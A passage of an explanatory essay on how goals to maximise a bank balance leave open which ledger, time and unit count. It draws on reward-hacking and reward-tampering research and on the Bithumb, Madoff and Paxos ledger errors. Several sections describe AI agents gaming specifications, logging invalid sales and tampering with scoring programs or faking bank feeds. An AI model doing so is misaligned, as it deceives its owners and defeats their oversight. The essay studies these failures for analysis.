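# What a balance goal refers to: which ledger, at what time, in what units

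## What does an instruction to maximise a balance leave open?

A balance goal is an instruction to an AI agent to make some amount of money as large as possible. In the textbook sense, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The AI agents given such instructions today are mostly language models that can use tools such as email, web search and a bank account. They work through long tasks without a person approving each step.

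*Vending-Bench 2* gives a typical instruction to maximise a balance. In this benchmark from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run small businesses, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. The prompt sets the primary goal as maximising profits and "your bank account balance over the course of one year", and adds that only the balance at the end of the year will count in the judging. Andon Labs clarified the scoring in this version so that agents would know exactly what to optimise. The wording is probably exact enough for an ordinary year of trading, but it becomes much less clear once the account can show money that nobody paid in.

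### Objectives, and what hard optimisation does to them

An objective is the standard by which an agent's choices count as better or worse. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, uses the term performance measure for a rule that scores the sequence of states the environment passes through. A rational agent takes whichever action it expects to score highest, given what it knows and has perceived. The rule must score the environment rather than the agent's opinion of its own performance, because an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by deluding itself. A bank balance seems to meet this requirement because the bank, not the agent, keeps the records, though they reflect the bank's view of who owes what to whom, which can be mistaken.

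The chapter's standard example is a robot vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. It can maximise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Awarding a point for each clean square at each moment prevents this, but a robot that does a mediocre job all day can still earn the same average as one that works furiously between long breaks. Russell and Norvig leave it to the reader to say which is preferable. Similarly, a balance can rise with no gain in wealth, and very different histories can produce the same average balance.

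A weak agent may never find the trick with the dirt. The general worry is called Goodhart's law, commonly put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines a version in which pushing up a proxy (a stand-in for what someone really wants) at first improves the real goal too, but past some point makes it worse.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) observed this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, where they trained agents on nine deliberately faulty measures and then scored them on the true ones. In one case, the agent controlled some of the cars at a point where a ramp joins a highway. The true aim was short journeys, but the faulty measure was average speed. Smaller models merged their cars and slowed the other traffic a little. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised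 average speed because the far more numerous cars on the highway kept moving, but it left the passengers on the ramp stranded. In five of the nine cases, the true score dropped as the agents grew more capable, and in four of those five it dropped suddenly. The other four cases showed no such drop, so a gap in the wording of an objective may not matter.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that whether the gap between a proxy and real achievement matters depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can get compared with that achievement. Optimisation stays useful if the extreme scores come mostly from real achievement, but becomes useless and then harmful if they come mostly from error. Balances seem prone to the second case, because a vending machine brings in tens of dollars a day while a clerical error can be almost any size. An agent that searches widely enough for high balances should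 therefore expect the highest ones to be errors.

Language models already exploit gaps of this sort in a task close to book-keeping. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something nobody intended. In the sales setting, it is the last day of the quarter and the model's valid sales fall short of its quota. Its emails also contain invalid sales, such as one that belongs to someone else, and a tool adds up whatever the model logs. Across all eight settings, training in step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of such exploits by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open models. Giving a model more room to reason had a weaker and less consistent effect. In the sales setting, it made OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro exploit the tool more often, and Anthropic's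 Claude models less often.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied objectives that score only outcomes, as a balance goal does. They proved that, under stated conditions, a capable enough maximiser of an imperfect objective does worse than an agent acting in ignorance, unless the objective carries an impractically large amount of information about what its designer wants. The main theorem assumes that the worth of one outcome reveals nothing about the worth of another, a strong assumption that they relax only in a special case. They also proved that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a well-chosen objective can do better than acting in ignorance even when it carries very little information. So "maximise your balance" might be a good instruction for a shopkeeper of limited ability but a bad one for a highly capable shopkeeper.

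### Ledgers, balances and entries

A ledger is a record of who holds or is owed how much, such as a bank's accounts or a blockchain (a record that many computers keep jointly). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes ledgers as holding claims on real or financial assets. A balance is the number a ledger shows for one account at one time.

An unbacked entry is a credit in a ledger with no asset, reserve or honoured claim behind it. If a clerk types four extra zeros, the account shows money that nobody paid in or agreed to owe. Backing is more complicated than this example suggests, because ordinary bank money is itself largely a set of promises. A reversal is the later removal or cancellation of an entry by whoever keeps the ledger.

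### The three open choices

An instruction to maximise an agent's balance leaves open which ledger the balance is in, when it is read and in what unit. Two of the faults that Pan and colleagues identify in measures are covering too little time or space and substituting a different quantity for the intended one. The choice of ledger or time can introduce the first fault, and the choice of unit can introduce the second. Designers of vending-machine tests have made these choices differently for nearly the same business.

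**Which ledger.** In Andon Labs' current test, card payments reach the bank account within a day, but coins and notes stay in the machine until the agent collects them. Cash still in the machine on the last night belongs to the business but adds nothing to the score, because it is not on the bank's ledger. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) instead scored net worth, which it defined as cash in hand plus cash still in the machine plus the value of unsold stock.

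An instruction to maximise a balance can leave open when the balance counts. The prompt with the $500 start contains both "over the course of one year" and "at the end of one year". The second phrase makes clear that Andon Labs will score the final balance. The first phrase alone could equally refer to the average balance over the year or the highest balance reached. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office. Its instructions were to generate profits, and it would go bankrupt if its money balance fell below $0. The balance therefore mattered on every day of the run, but only for whether it was negative.

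**In what units.** The original test valued unsold stock at its wholesale price. *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation of 20 machines over 180 days, likewise asks for the highest net assets at the end, defined as cash plus the cost of all unexpired stock. Andon Labs' newer prompt excludes unrealised profits and counts only the bank balance. If an agent buys and receives $100 of crisps on the final afternoon, its score falls by $100 under the newer prompt but doesn't change under the other two measures.

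*AutoVend* has the most careful wording of these, but it still has a gap. Its prompt states that only selling above unit cost increases net assets. That may well be true inside the simulation, but it would be false if banks posted mistaken credits, because the prompt's own definition of net assets counts cash whatever its source.

Units also raise the question of whether the person wanted dollars or the things dollars buy. For nearly everyone who gives such an instruction, money is a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a small model to show how badly an agent can do when its objective rewards a means for its own sake. The agent can wait in an ordinary state with a reward of 0, or pass through a middle state with a reward of −1 to reach a goal with a large reward, after which it must spend a long time back in the ordinary state. If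 the objective credits the middle state with even a twentieth of the goal's reward, the best plan under that objective is to stay there for good. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst result available. The paper has no example about money, but an agent scored on its balance similarly has a standing reason to keep holding money and never spend it.

### The $500 account

One small example can test every version of the goal. An account starts at $500, and honest trade adds $20 a day for ten days. The bank records the balance once a day, at closing, after that day's $20 has come in.

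In a second version, the same trade takes place, but on day 4 the bank also posts an unbacked credit of $1,000,000, which it reverses on day 6 before that day's reading. The million therefore appears only in the readings for days 4 and 5. The agent spends none of it, and sales continue as before.

Both agents had the same instruction: maximise your balance. Did the second one do better?

The two are identical as traders, so if "better" means more skilful, the answer is no. But the instruction was about the balance, and it doesn't specify which reading counts. One owner might judge by the day 5 statement, another by the day 10 statement, and a third by the average of all ten readings. An owner might also use the shop's own sales book instead of the bank's ledger, and the million never appeared there. Or the owner might ask what the agent could have bought on day 5, which depends on whether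 a seller would have accepted the payment and whether the bank would have tried to recover the money.

More information about the account would not settle the question, because the date and amount of every entry are already known. The owner's instruction is incomplete. The missing detail also determines whether an agent that foresaw the reversal would have any reason to care about it.

### Reward and goal

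So far "objective" has meant both a reward and a goal, which can differ in a trained system. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and score, a reward is a number that a program computes for the system's behaviour, and training uses it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A goal is whatever the trained system steers towards when it acts. An instruction in a prompt is a third thing, text that the system may or may not adopt as its goal.

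Much theory treats reward and goal as the same thing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) models an agent that maximises the expected sum of the rewards it receives. The paper distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent gets, from the intended reward, which would reflect the task. In its example, an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. If the agent rewrites the program that counts the diamonds, its observed reward goes up while the diamonds stay where they were. Tampering means changing the measure of success in this way instead of changing the thing it was meant to measure.

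Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training a system with reward does not by default make reward its goal, though it can. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A system rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at doing so, and it need never think about reward. Training does select for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies high reward, so this selection does not show that the system will pursue reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it.

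In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes imagines a system that is rewarded when a person presses a button in plain view. After a few presses, the system wants the button pressed. The person then gives it $100,000 in an account and promises to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account, after a year of checks for foul play. The system would plausibly work hard to fill the account, but it would care about the money only as a way to get the button pressed.

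A system trained to run a shop might therefore end up with any of several goals: a high number in the account, a high score from the grader (the program that assigns reward), or a shop that does good business. In ordinary trading these goals all lead to the same actions, so watching the system trade won't show which one it has. An unbacked million in the account is one of the few events that could reveal the difference.

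Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) forced such a separation in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints from an o3 training run that included no safety training, and trained copies further on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader evidently grew during the run. The method cannot show whether the model valued the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else, which is much of what having a definite goal would involve.

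Most of the analysis below assumes an agent that has a definite goal and pursues it competently. The evidence on whether real trained systems have such a goal comes after the theory.

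## What is a ledger entry, and when is it unbacked?

In the $500 account, the bank posted a $1,000,000 credit with nothing to back it. Both the $500 and the $1,000,000 are numbers in the bank's ledger. The bank doesn't set aside $500 in notes for the shop. It owes the shop $500, and must pay that sum out in cash or send it to someone else when the shop asks. So any difference between the two amounts must lie in what the bank owes and what assets it can use to pay.

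### The layers under a bank balance

An agent that checks its balance usually gets the number from an app or an API. That number is a copy of an entry in the bank's books, and the copy can be wrong or out of date. If an app wrongly showed $1,000,500 while the books still had $500, a card payment of $600 would normally fail.

The books can also be wrong. If a clerk credits the million by mistake, the books include it, but a court that looked at how the entry was made would probably find that the bank never owed the money.

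The central bank keeps another ledger, in which commercial banks have accounts. The balances in those accounts are the banks' reserves. Suppose the shop pays $100 to a supplier that uses a different bank. The shop's bank takes $100 off the shop's balance, the central bank moves $100 of reserves from the shop's bank to the supplier's bank, and the supplier's bank adds $100 to the supplier's balance. Many payment systems add up a batch of payments and move reserves only for the difference. If the shop and the supplier used the same bank, no reserves would move, because the bank would just lower the shop's balance and raise the supplier's.

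A mistaken credit can therefore appear in the bank's books but not in the central bank's, because typing in the million brings no reserves into the bank. The missing reserves become a practical problem when the customer tries to send the money elsewhere.

### How a loan creates a deposit

Banks create most money by typing it into an account, so that alone can't make an entry unbacked. In *Money creation in the modern economy* (2014), Michael McLeay, Amar Radia and Ryland Thomas of the Bank of England explain that a bank makes a loan by crediting the borrower's account with new money, not by lending out another customer's savings. At the time, bank deposits made up 97% of the money that people and businesses in Britain held.

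Such a credit differs from a mistaken one. For example, a small bank might credit a shop with $1,000,000 because it lent the shop that amount, or because a clerk made an error.

| | At the start | After the loan | After the mistaken credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves at the central bank | $1.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Loans that customers must repay | $9.0m | $10.0m | $9.0m |
| **Total assets** | **$10.0m** | **$11.0m** | **$10.0m** |
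| Deposits the bank owes | $9.5m | $10.5m | $10.5m |
| **Capital (assets minus deposits)** | **$0.5m** | **$0.5m** | **−$0.5m** |

The loan and the mistake both raise the shop's balance by a million, so you can't tell them apart from the balance alone. Both add a million to what the bank owes, but only the loan also adds a million to what others owe the bank. If the bank really owed the million entered by mistake, its debts would exceed its assets and it would be insolvent.

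In practice the bank would reverse the entry or, if the shop had already spent the money, demand it back. The bank's resulting claim on the shop can hardly be the asset that backs the credit, since the bank has that claim only because the credit was wrong. The borrower's promise to repay does back the deposit, because the bank accepted that promise in exchange for it.

McLeay and colleagues also describe limits on how much money banks can create. A borrower usually spends the loan, and the bank then needs reserves to pay other banks. The bank must also find borrowers who will pay enough interest and are likely to repay, and regulators require it to keep capital against losses. When a borrower repays a loan out of a deposit, that money disappears.

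A backed entry does not necessarily make its holder richer. After the loan, the shop has a million dollars more in its account and a million dollars more debt, so its net worth (cash plus the value of other holdings, minus debts) has not changed. An agent scored on its final bank balance could therefore score very well by borrowing on the last afternoon, and the whole balance would be backed.

### Bitcoin, and an exchange's record of bitcoin

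A bitcoin on its blockchain is not a claim on anyone, since no bank or company has promised to redeem it for anything. The blockchain records which cryptographic keys can move which coins, and many computers check each new transaction against shared rules, including a cap of 21 million coins. There is no underlying ledger to check these records against. Central bank reserves are formally a debt of the central bank, but they resemble bitcoin in that the bank can pay this debt only with more of its own money. Backing becomes a question when a ledger refers to something outside itself.

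An exchange's internal books are a ledger of that sort. Exchanges such as South Korea's Bithumb keep customers' coins in wallets they control, and record trades in an internal ledger instead of on the blockchain. This is faster and cheaper, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026). A customer whose account shows one bitcoin has a claim on the exchange, much like a bank deposit. The customer receives a bitcoin on the blockchain only when they withdraw it and the exchange sends one from its wallets.

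A bank can back its deposits with loans. South Korean law requires an exchange to hold the same type and quantity of assets that its users have entrusted to it, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Financial watchdog moves to fully investigate Bithumb after Bitcoin mishap* (2026) explains. A Korean exchange must therefore back its users' bitcoin balances with an equal amount of bitcoin.

### Authority and a matching asset

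An entry is backed if somebody with authority to commit the ledger's keeper made or approved it, and the keeper has a matching asset or claim of whatever kind the law or the keeper's own promises require.

Authority and matching usually go together, but an entry can have one without the other. If an exchange with 175 spare bitcoins credits a customer with 100 of them by mistake, the coins exist but nobody agreed to give them away. If the head of a brokerage tells the staff to list shares that the firm never bought, the entry has all the authority the firm can give it, but no shares match it.

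Backing is also a matter of degree. Loans to failing businesses are weak assets, so a bank full of them has deposits that are only partly backed. An entry that began with nothing behind it can also become backed later, if a rich enough firm decides to honour it by paying for the missing asset itself. An entry can be valid under its ledger's own rules even if no reserves stand behind it.

### Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoins

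Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, made a very large entry that met neither condition on the evening of Friday 6 February 2026. It was running a "random box" promotion with prizes of 2,000 to 50,000 won (roughly $1.40 to $34) and owed the winners 620,000 won (about $420) in total. An employee typed the payment unit as BTC instead of won, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb recovers most of 620,000 Bitcoins erroneously sent in promotion* (2026), and Bithumb credited the winners with 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $41 billion. One winner's account showed 50,000 bitcoins, worth nearly 4.9 trillion won.

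Bithumb held far fewer coins than that. At the end of September 2025 it had 42,794, of which 42,619 belonged to customers and 175 to the company, according to Financial News' *60 Trillion Won Printed Out of Thin Air* (2026). By February the total was probably about 46,000. The typing error raised the number of bitcoins on the internal ledger from that level to roughly 665,000 but created no coins on the blockchain.

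Reports differ on how many people received the coins. Free Malaysia Today's *Crypto firm accidentally sends US$44bil in bitcoins to users* refers to 695 affected customers, while most later accounts give 249. 한 explains in the Kookmin Ilbo newspaper report *62만원 주려다 비트코인 62만개 쐈다…빗썸, 초유의 사고* that 695 people took part in the promotion, but Bithumb credited only the 249 who had opened their boxes. The sums support this, since 620,000 won comes to about 2,490 won each for 249 winners but about 890 won each for 695, which is less than the smallest prize. The larger figure seems to be the number of accounts that Bithumb restricted.

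Bithumb paid out the prizes at 7:00 p.m. and noticed the error at 7:20. It began to block trading and withdrawals at 7:35 and finished at 7:40, so the "35 minutes" in its public statement is the time from the payout to the start of the freeze. Some winners had already sold by then. The price of bitcoin on Bithumb fell 17%, to about 81.1 million won, around 7:30. The company said the price returned to normal within five minutes.

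The winners had sold 1,788 bitcoins. Bithumb recovered the other 618,212, or 99.7% of the total, the same day, just by changing the numbers in its own ledger. The sold coins were harder to deal with, because other customers had paid for them in won and now held the entries. Those buyers had done nothing wrong, and Bithumb could not delete their balances without taking their money.

Bithumb decided to honour the buyers' entries. It owned far fewer than 1,788 bitcoins and said it had used company assets to buy the rest, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026). The entries were unbacked when Bithumb first made them, but became fully backed because the company paid for the missing coins. Bithumb also pursued the sellers, and within a day it had recovered 93% of what they had sold, leaving the equivalent of about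 125 bitcoins outstanding.

It is less clear whether anything left the exchange. 한 reported the day after the error that no coins had gone to outside wallets. A November report in the business daily Etoday, *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고* (박, 2026), described Bithumb's later lawsuits as covering coins that users had sold or withdrawn. Both could be right if some sellers withdrew other assets bought with the proceeds, but neither report confirms this.

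The false balances changed the value of sound ones for as long as the two could be traded against each other, so people who had never received a prize also lost money. Some sold in a panic as the price dropped. Bithumb's chief executive, Lee Jae-won, told parliament that the exchange had forcibly closed the positions of about 30 customers (Kim, 2026, *Bithumb ‘ghost coin’ incident happened two more times*). Bithumb has paid about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*).

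#### How the entry got through

The checks on authority failed before the checks on matching could apply. Lee Jae-won said a system upgrade had left out the step requiring several people to approve a payout. Lawmakers said only an assistant-manager-level employee had approved this one. Bithumb also had no separate account to limit what a promotion could pay, and its system did not reject a payout larger than the exchange's total holdings. When a lawmaker asked whether Bithumb could have credited 10 million bitcoins, nearly half of all that can ever exist, Lee agreed that in theory it could. The company had made two earlier mistaken payouts, both very small, and had recovered them.

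Bithumb compared its ledger with its wallets only once a day, so an error entered at 7:00 p.m. and frozen by 7:40 can fall entirely between two checks. South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) inspected the five main exchanges. According to its *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026), three of the five ran the comparison on a 24-hour cycle, and exchanges had no adequate means of halting trade automatically when ledger and wallets disagreed. 채 (2026), in *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*, reported that four exchanges needed only one person's approval to release a payment. The FSC responded with a plan for checks every five minutes.

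The inspectors also found deficiencies in Bithumb's internal controls. The authorities had still not decided on a penalty by late October 2026, according to 정's *빗썸, '유령코인' 악몽에 해킹까지…당국 제재·IPO 리스크 확산*.

Such mistakes also happen outside cryptocurrency. In 2018 an employee of the South Korean broker Samsung Securities entered shares instead of cash when paying a dividend to staff. The error created more shares than the company was authorised to issue, and some of them traded on the market.

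#### What the courts decided

Four users did not return what they had made from the coins, and Bithumb sued them in March 2026 under article 741 of the Civil Act, which requires a person who gains at someone else's expense without legal cause to give the gain back. *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목* (홍, 2026) quotes a lawyer, Kim Dong-hwan, who thought Bithumb had a strong case. The company had clearly announced the size of the prizes, so the winners would have known they had received too much.

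The Seoul Central District Court ruled for Bithumb on 26 August in a case worth about 5 million won, and again the next day in one worth about 194 million won. Both judgments became final in September. Bithumb won a third case, over about 14.8 million won, in October, and that judgment became final on 25 November. A ruling on the last and largest case, worth about 430 million won, is due on 19 January 2027. The four claims total about 644 million won, the price of six or seven bitcoins on the evening of the error, so Bithumb seems to have recovered most of the outstanding 125 bitcoins without suing.

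It was also unclear whether the sellers owed bitcoins or won. Lee Chan-jin, the governor of the Financial Supervisory Service, which supervises the exchanges, said that those who sold without checking with Bithumb had to return the original assets. He called their position "catastrophic" because the price had since risen, according to Jin (2026), in *Bithumb’s Bitcoin blooper exposes structural weakness at crypto exchanges*. The judgment of 27 August instead concerned the proceeds of the sale, according to 홍 (2026), in *법원 "오지급 비트코인 매각대금 돌려줘야"…빗썸 1심 승소*. A person who sold one bitcoin at 81 million won and had to replace it at 104 million, its price on Bithumb the following day, would be 23 million won worse off than if the error had never happened.

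### Which balance counted in the Madoff fraud

Bithumb knew what its ledger should have shown, and could correct most of it within a day. In the fraud run by the New York financier Bernard Madoff, false entries had built up over decades, and many customers had lived on money they withdrew against them. When his firm collapsed in December 2008, somebody had to decide what each customer's balance really was.

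Madoff told his customers that he was trading shares in large companies for them, but he bought none. The firm put their deposits into a bank account and paid withdrawals out of it. Its staff used past prices to make up trades that showed steady profits on the customers' statements. Unlike Bithumb's entries, these were authorized, because the firm that kept the books made them on Madoff's orders, but there were no shares to match them. The final statements, for November 2008, added up to about $65 billion. Customers who had paid in more than they took out had lost roughly $20 billion.

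A court-appointed trustee, Irving Picard, had to share out whatever he could recover. The Securities Investor Protection Act, the US law on failed brokerages, divides customer property in proportion to each customer's "net equity". This is roughly what the broker would have owed the customer if it had sold the customer's securities on the day the case began. Madoff's firm had no such securities, so the definition did not produce an obvious number. Some customers wanted to use the balance on their last statement, but Picard used the total cash each customer had paid in minus the total they had taken out.

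The choice made a large difference to individual customers. Suppose one customer paid in $1 million in 1990, later withdrew $1.2 million and had a final statement of $3 million. Another paid in $1 million in 2007, withdrew nothing and had a final statement of $1.1 million. If the trustee has $500,000 to divide between them, dividing it in proportion to their final statements gives the early customer about $366,000 and the late one about $134,000. Under net cash, the early customer gets nothing and the late one gets all $500,000.

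The customers who wanted their claims based on the last statement had a serious case. The Act refers to a customer's securities positions, and the statements were the only account of those positions they had ever received. Many had planned their retirements around the figures and paid tax on the reported gains. The failure of another broker, New Times Securities, also offered a precedent of sorts. Customers whose statements listed real mutual funds had received claims based on those statements, even though the broker had never bought the funds.

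In August 2011 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided in favour of Picard's method. It reasoned that the only accurate entries in the customers' records were the deposits and withdrawals. Paying people according to the statements would have treated invented profits as real and let Madoff's arbitrary choices determine who got the money. The court distinguished New Times because the statements in that case showed what the customers would have earned if the broker had done as it promised. Madoff had chosen his trades with hindsight, so no honest broker could have produced the same results. The court accepted that the last statement would often be the better guide in an ordinary case, and it did not make net cash the rule for every failed brokerage.

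Even the net cash figures were not backed when the firm failed, because it had used most of the money to pay earlier withdrawals. They were the legally recognised claims, and Picard had to find assets to match them. He has since recovered more than $14 billion, including large sums from investors who had taken out more than they put in.

The 2011 ruling settled which entries to count and over what period, but it left open whether a dollar paid in during 1990 should count as one dollar in 2008. Prices in the United States rose by about 65% between those years, so a customer who deposited $1 million in 1990 and withdrew nothing would have needed about $1.65 million in 2008 to buy the same things, yet had a claim for $1 million. Some long-standing customers asked for an adjustment for inflation or interest, which the Second Circuit refused in February 2015. The Act did not provide for one, and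 the court saw the Act's purpose as returning customers' property, not making up for what the money could have earned or bought in the meantime. An adjustment would also have moved money from recent customers to early ones, because all of them were paid from the same limited fund.

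## If the goal names one ledger, does an unbacked entry satisfy it?

Each of Madoff's customers had an account with one firm, but a court still had to decide what their balances were. A named-ledger goal, one defined by the number in a particular ledger, can raise the same problem. Suppose the instruction for the $500 account had been "maximise your balance in this bank's ledger". We would know which bank the owner meant, but not whether the mistaken $1,000,000 counted, because "your balance in this ledger" can mean at least four things.

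### Four meanings of a balance in a ledger

The shown balance is the number the agent sees in an app, an API or a statement. The unbacked million satisfies a goal about the shown balance as soon as the app displays it. A fault in the app or a fake screen the agent made for itself would also satisfy the goal by showing the same number, even if nothing at the bank had changed.

The stored balance is the number in the bank's own record. After the clerk's error, the record for day 4 holds $1,000,580, so the unbacked entry satisfies this goal too. A faulty app would not satisfy it, because the record would still hold $580.

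The valid balance is the number that the ledger's rules support. A bank's rules include its approval procedures, its contract with the customer and the law on mistaken payments. Under those rules, the valid balance on day 4 is probably $580. Some other ledgers have rules that are almost entirely software, so an entry there can be valid with nothing backing it.

The payable balance is the amount that the customer can rightfully claim and the debtor can pay. An unbacked entry almost by definition fails at least one of these conditions. A large bank could easily pay the shop a million dollars but doesn't owe it, while a small issuer might owe the full amount but be unable to pay it. If somebody later decides to honour the entry, as Bithumb did for the people who had bought its mistaken bitcoins, it becomes payable from then on.

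On an ordinary day all four numbers are the same. At closing on day 3, for example, each of them is $560.

### Paxos and the $300 trillion

In October 2025, the company Paxos made valid ledger entries that had no reserves behind them. Paxos issues PYUSD, PayPal's stablecoin, a blockchain token that the issuer promises to redeem for one dollar. Paxos creates ("mints") one token for each dollar a customer pays in and destroys ("burns") one for each dollar a customer withdraws. The reserve consists of bank deposits, US Treasury debt and similar assets, according to American Banker's *Paxos mints, burns $300 trillion in PayPal stablecoin error*.

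A program on the Ethereum blockchain keeps the token's balances. Paxos's *pyusd-contract*, the public documentation for that program, describes a "supply controller", an address that can mint and burn tokens. Paxos intends the controller to do this only as cash moves in and out of the reserve. The program can check which address gave the order, but it can't check Paxos's bank accounts.

Paxos minted 300 trillion tokens at 3:12 p.m. New York time on Wednesday 15 October, according to The Block's *Paxos mistakenly mints $300 trillion PYUSD on Ethereum, citing tech error* (2025). Their face value was more than twice the world's annual economic output. The company had evidently wanted 300 million. DL News' *Paxos’ $300tn stablecoin blunder sparks confusion amid firm’s trust charter bid* reported that the same wallet had burned 300 million tokens a few minutes earlier and minted 300 million after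 the mistaken tokens were gone.

The likely cause is a unit conversion done twice. The program counts in millionths of a token, so it records 300 million PYUSD as 300 trillion units. Brett Hemenway Falk, in *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted*, thinks it highly likely that an employee entered the converted figure into a form that multiplied it by a million again. (Falk's title understates the amount, but the blockchain records in the article show 300 trillion.) Paxos has said only that it made an internal technical error. In 2019, a decimal error led Tether, another stablecoin issuer, to mint $5 billion instead of $50 million.

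Paxos burned the tokens 111 blocks later. Ethereum has a slot for a new block every 12 seconds, so the mistake lasted about 22 minutes. Some early reports said Paxos had sent the tokens to a dead address, which nobody can spend from. Falk explains that this would have left them in the recorded total supply, whereas burning removed them.

The reserve could have covered almost none of the new tokens. For the day of the error, the accounting firm KPMG counted about $2.65 billion in assets against 2.64 billion tokens, according to ChainCatcher's *PYUSD Verification Report*. Spread over 300 trillion tokens, those assets would be less than one cent for every $1,000 of tokens.

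Ethereum nevertheless processed the mint like any other transaction, because it came from an address with the power to mint. The tokens never left Paxos's own wallets, DL News reported, so nobody outside the company gained a claim on it. If they had landed in an agent's wallet, the agent's shown, stored and valid balances would all have been $300 trillion for 22 minutes.

Even the validity of the tokens is open to dispute. Paxos says it mints tokens only against cash, which is a rule of sorts, and the company broke it. The tokens were valid only if "the ledger's own rules" means the rules that the software enforces. An owner who sets a goal about the valid balance would have to say which kind of rule counts.

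A valid entry can also be removed. The program has a role that can freeze any address and then wipe its balance. Paxos says it needs this power for court orders and other legal demands, and it undertakes not to freeze addresses on its own initiative. If the tokens had reached a stranger who refused to return them, the software would have allowed Paxos to remove them, though it might have needed a legal order first.

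The table compares the Paxos tokens with two versions of day 4 in the $500 account.

| | Shown balance | Stored balance | Valid balance | Payable balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app wrongly adds a million, but the bank's books are right | $1,000,580 | $580 | $580 | $580 |
| A clerk credits a million by mistake | $1,000,580 | $1,000,580 | Probably $580 | $580 |
| Paxos mints 300 trillion tokens in its own wallet | $300 trillion | $300 trillion | $300 trillion under the software's rules | Nothing |

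A stored balance also has a maximum, because computers usually keep a number in a field of fixed width. The PYUSD program uses 256-bit fields, which can hold about 10⁷⁷ units, so even Paxos's mistake was far below the limit. A signed 32-bit field that counts cents can't go above $21,474,836.47. If a deposit would push the balance past the maximum, the software may refuse it, or the balance may wrap round and become negative.

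An agent that maximises the stored balance in such a field therefore has a highest balance it can reach. At $20 a day the shop would need about 2,900 years to reach it, but a single false entry could set it at once. The agent might not stop there, because it could still try to prevent anyone from changing the number before the owner read it.

### Tampering with the scoring program or with its inputs

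In the $500 account the agent only receives the false credit, but a more capable agent might produce one. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can raise its reward without doing the task. It can change the program that computes the reward, or the information that the program receives. They illustrate both with variants of their rocks-and-diamonds example. In the basic version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

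One variant lets the agent change the scoring program. Two tiles control the weights that the program gives to rocks and diamonds, and stepping on a tile switches its weight between +1 and −1. The program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds by mistake. A user on the grid corrects both weights if the agent walks past. The designer hopes that the agent will visit the user and then collect diamonds, but an agent that maximises the reward it receives will do better by setting both weights to +1 and bringing in both rocks and diamonds.

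For a balance, we can let cash stand for diamonds and debts for rocks. The scoring program computes cash minus debts. If an agent that can edit the program changes the minus sign to a plus, borrowing $100 then raises its score by $200, because the cash and the debt each add $100.

In the other variant, the agent can't change the weights. The agent and the scoring program both get their input from one camera, which covers only four tiles. By stepping on a special tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to the camera's image, and the fake moves with the camera. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The scoring program still counts correctly, but it is counting diamonds that don't exist. The equivalent for a balance would be to leave the scoring program unchanged and send it a false reply from the bank's API.

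The fake diamonds make it harder for the agent to navigate, because it needs the camera to see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues note that the incentive to tamper is stronger when the agent and the scoring program have separate sources of information. An agent that faked its only bank feed would likewise no longer know whether its next card payment would go through. If the owner's dashboard had a separate feed, the agent could fake that one and keep its own accurate.

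A false entry that the agent makes in the bank's own books is harder to classify. By the paper's definition, an agent tampers with the inputs if it changes, beyond the intended range, how the scoring program's observations relate to the features of the world that matter for the task. Whether the false entry counts as tampering therefore depends on the task. If the owner wants profitable trade, the books are part of how the program observes that trade, and making the false entry is tampering. If the task is to have a large number in the books, the false entry satisfies the goal, even though the agent may have broken the law to make it.

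The clerk's error isn't tampering on either view, because the agent had no part in it. Methods that remove an agent's reasons to tamper therefore wouldn't address this case, since even an honest agent could have a goal that the million satisfies.

### Goals defined over a model of the world

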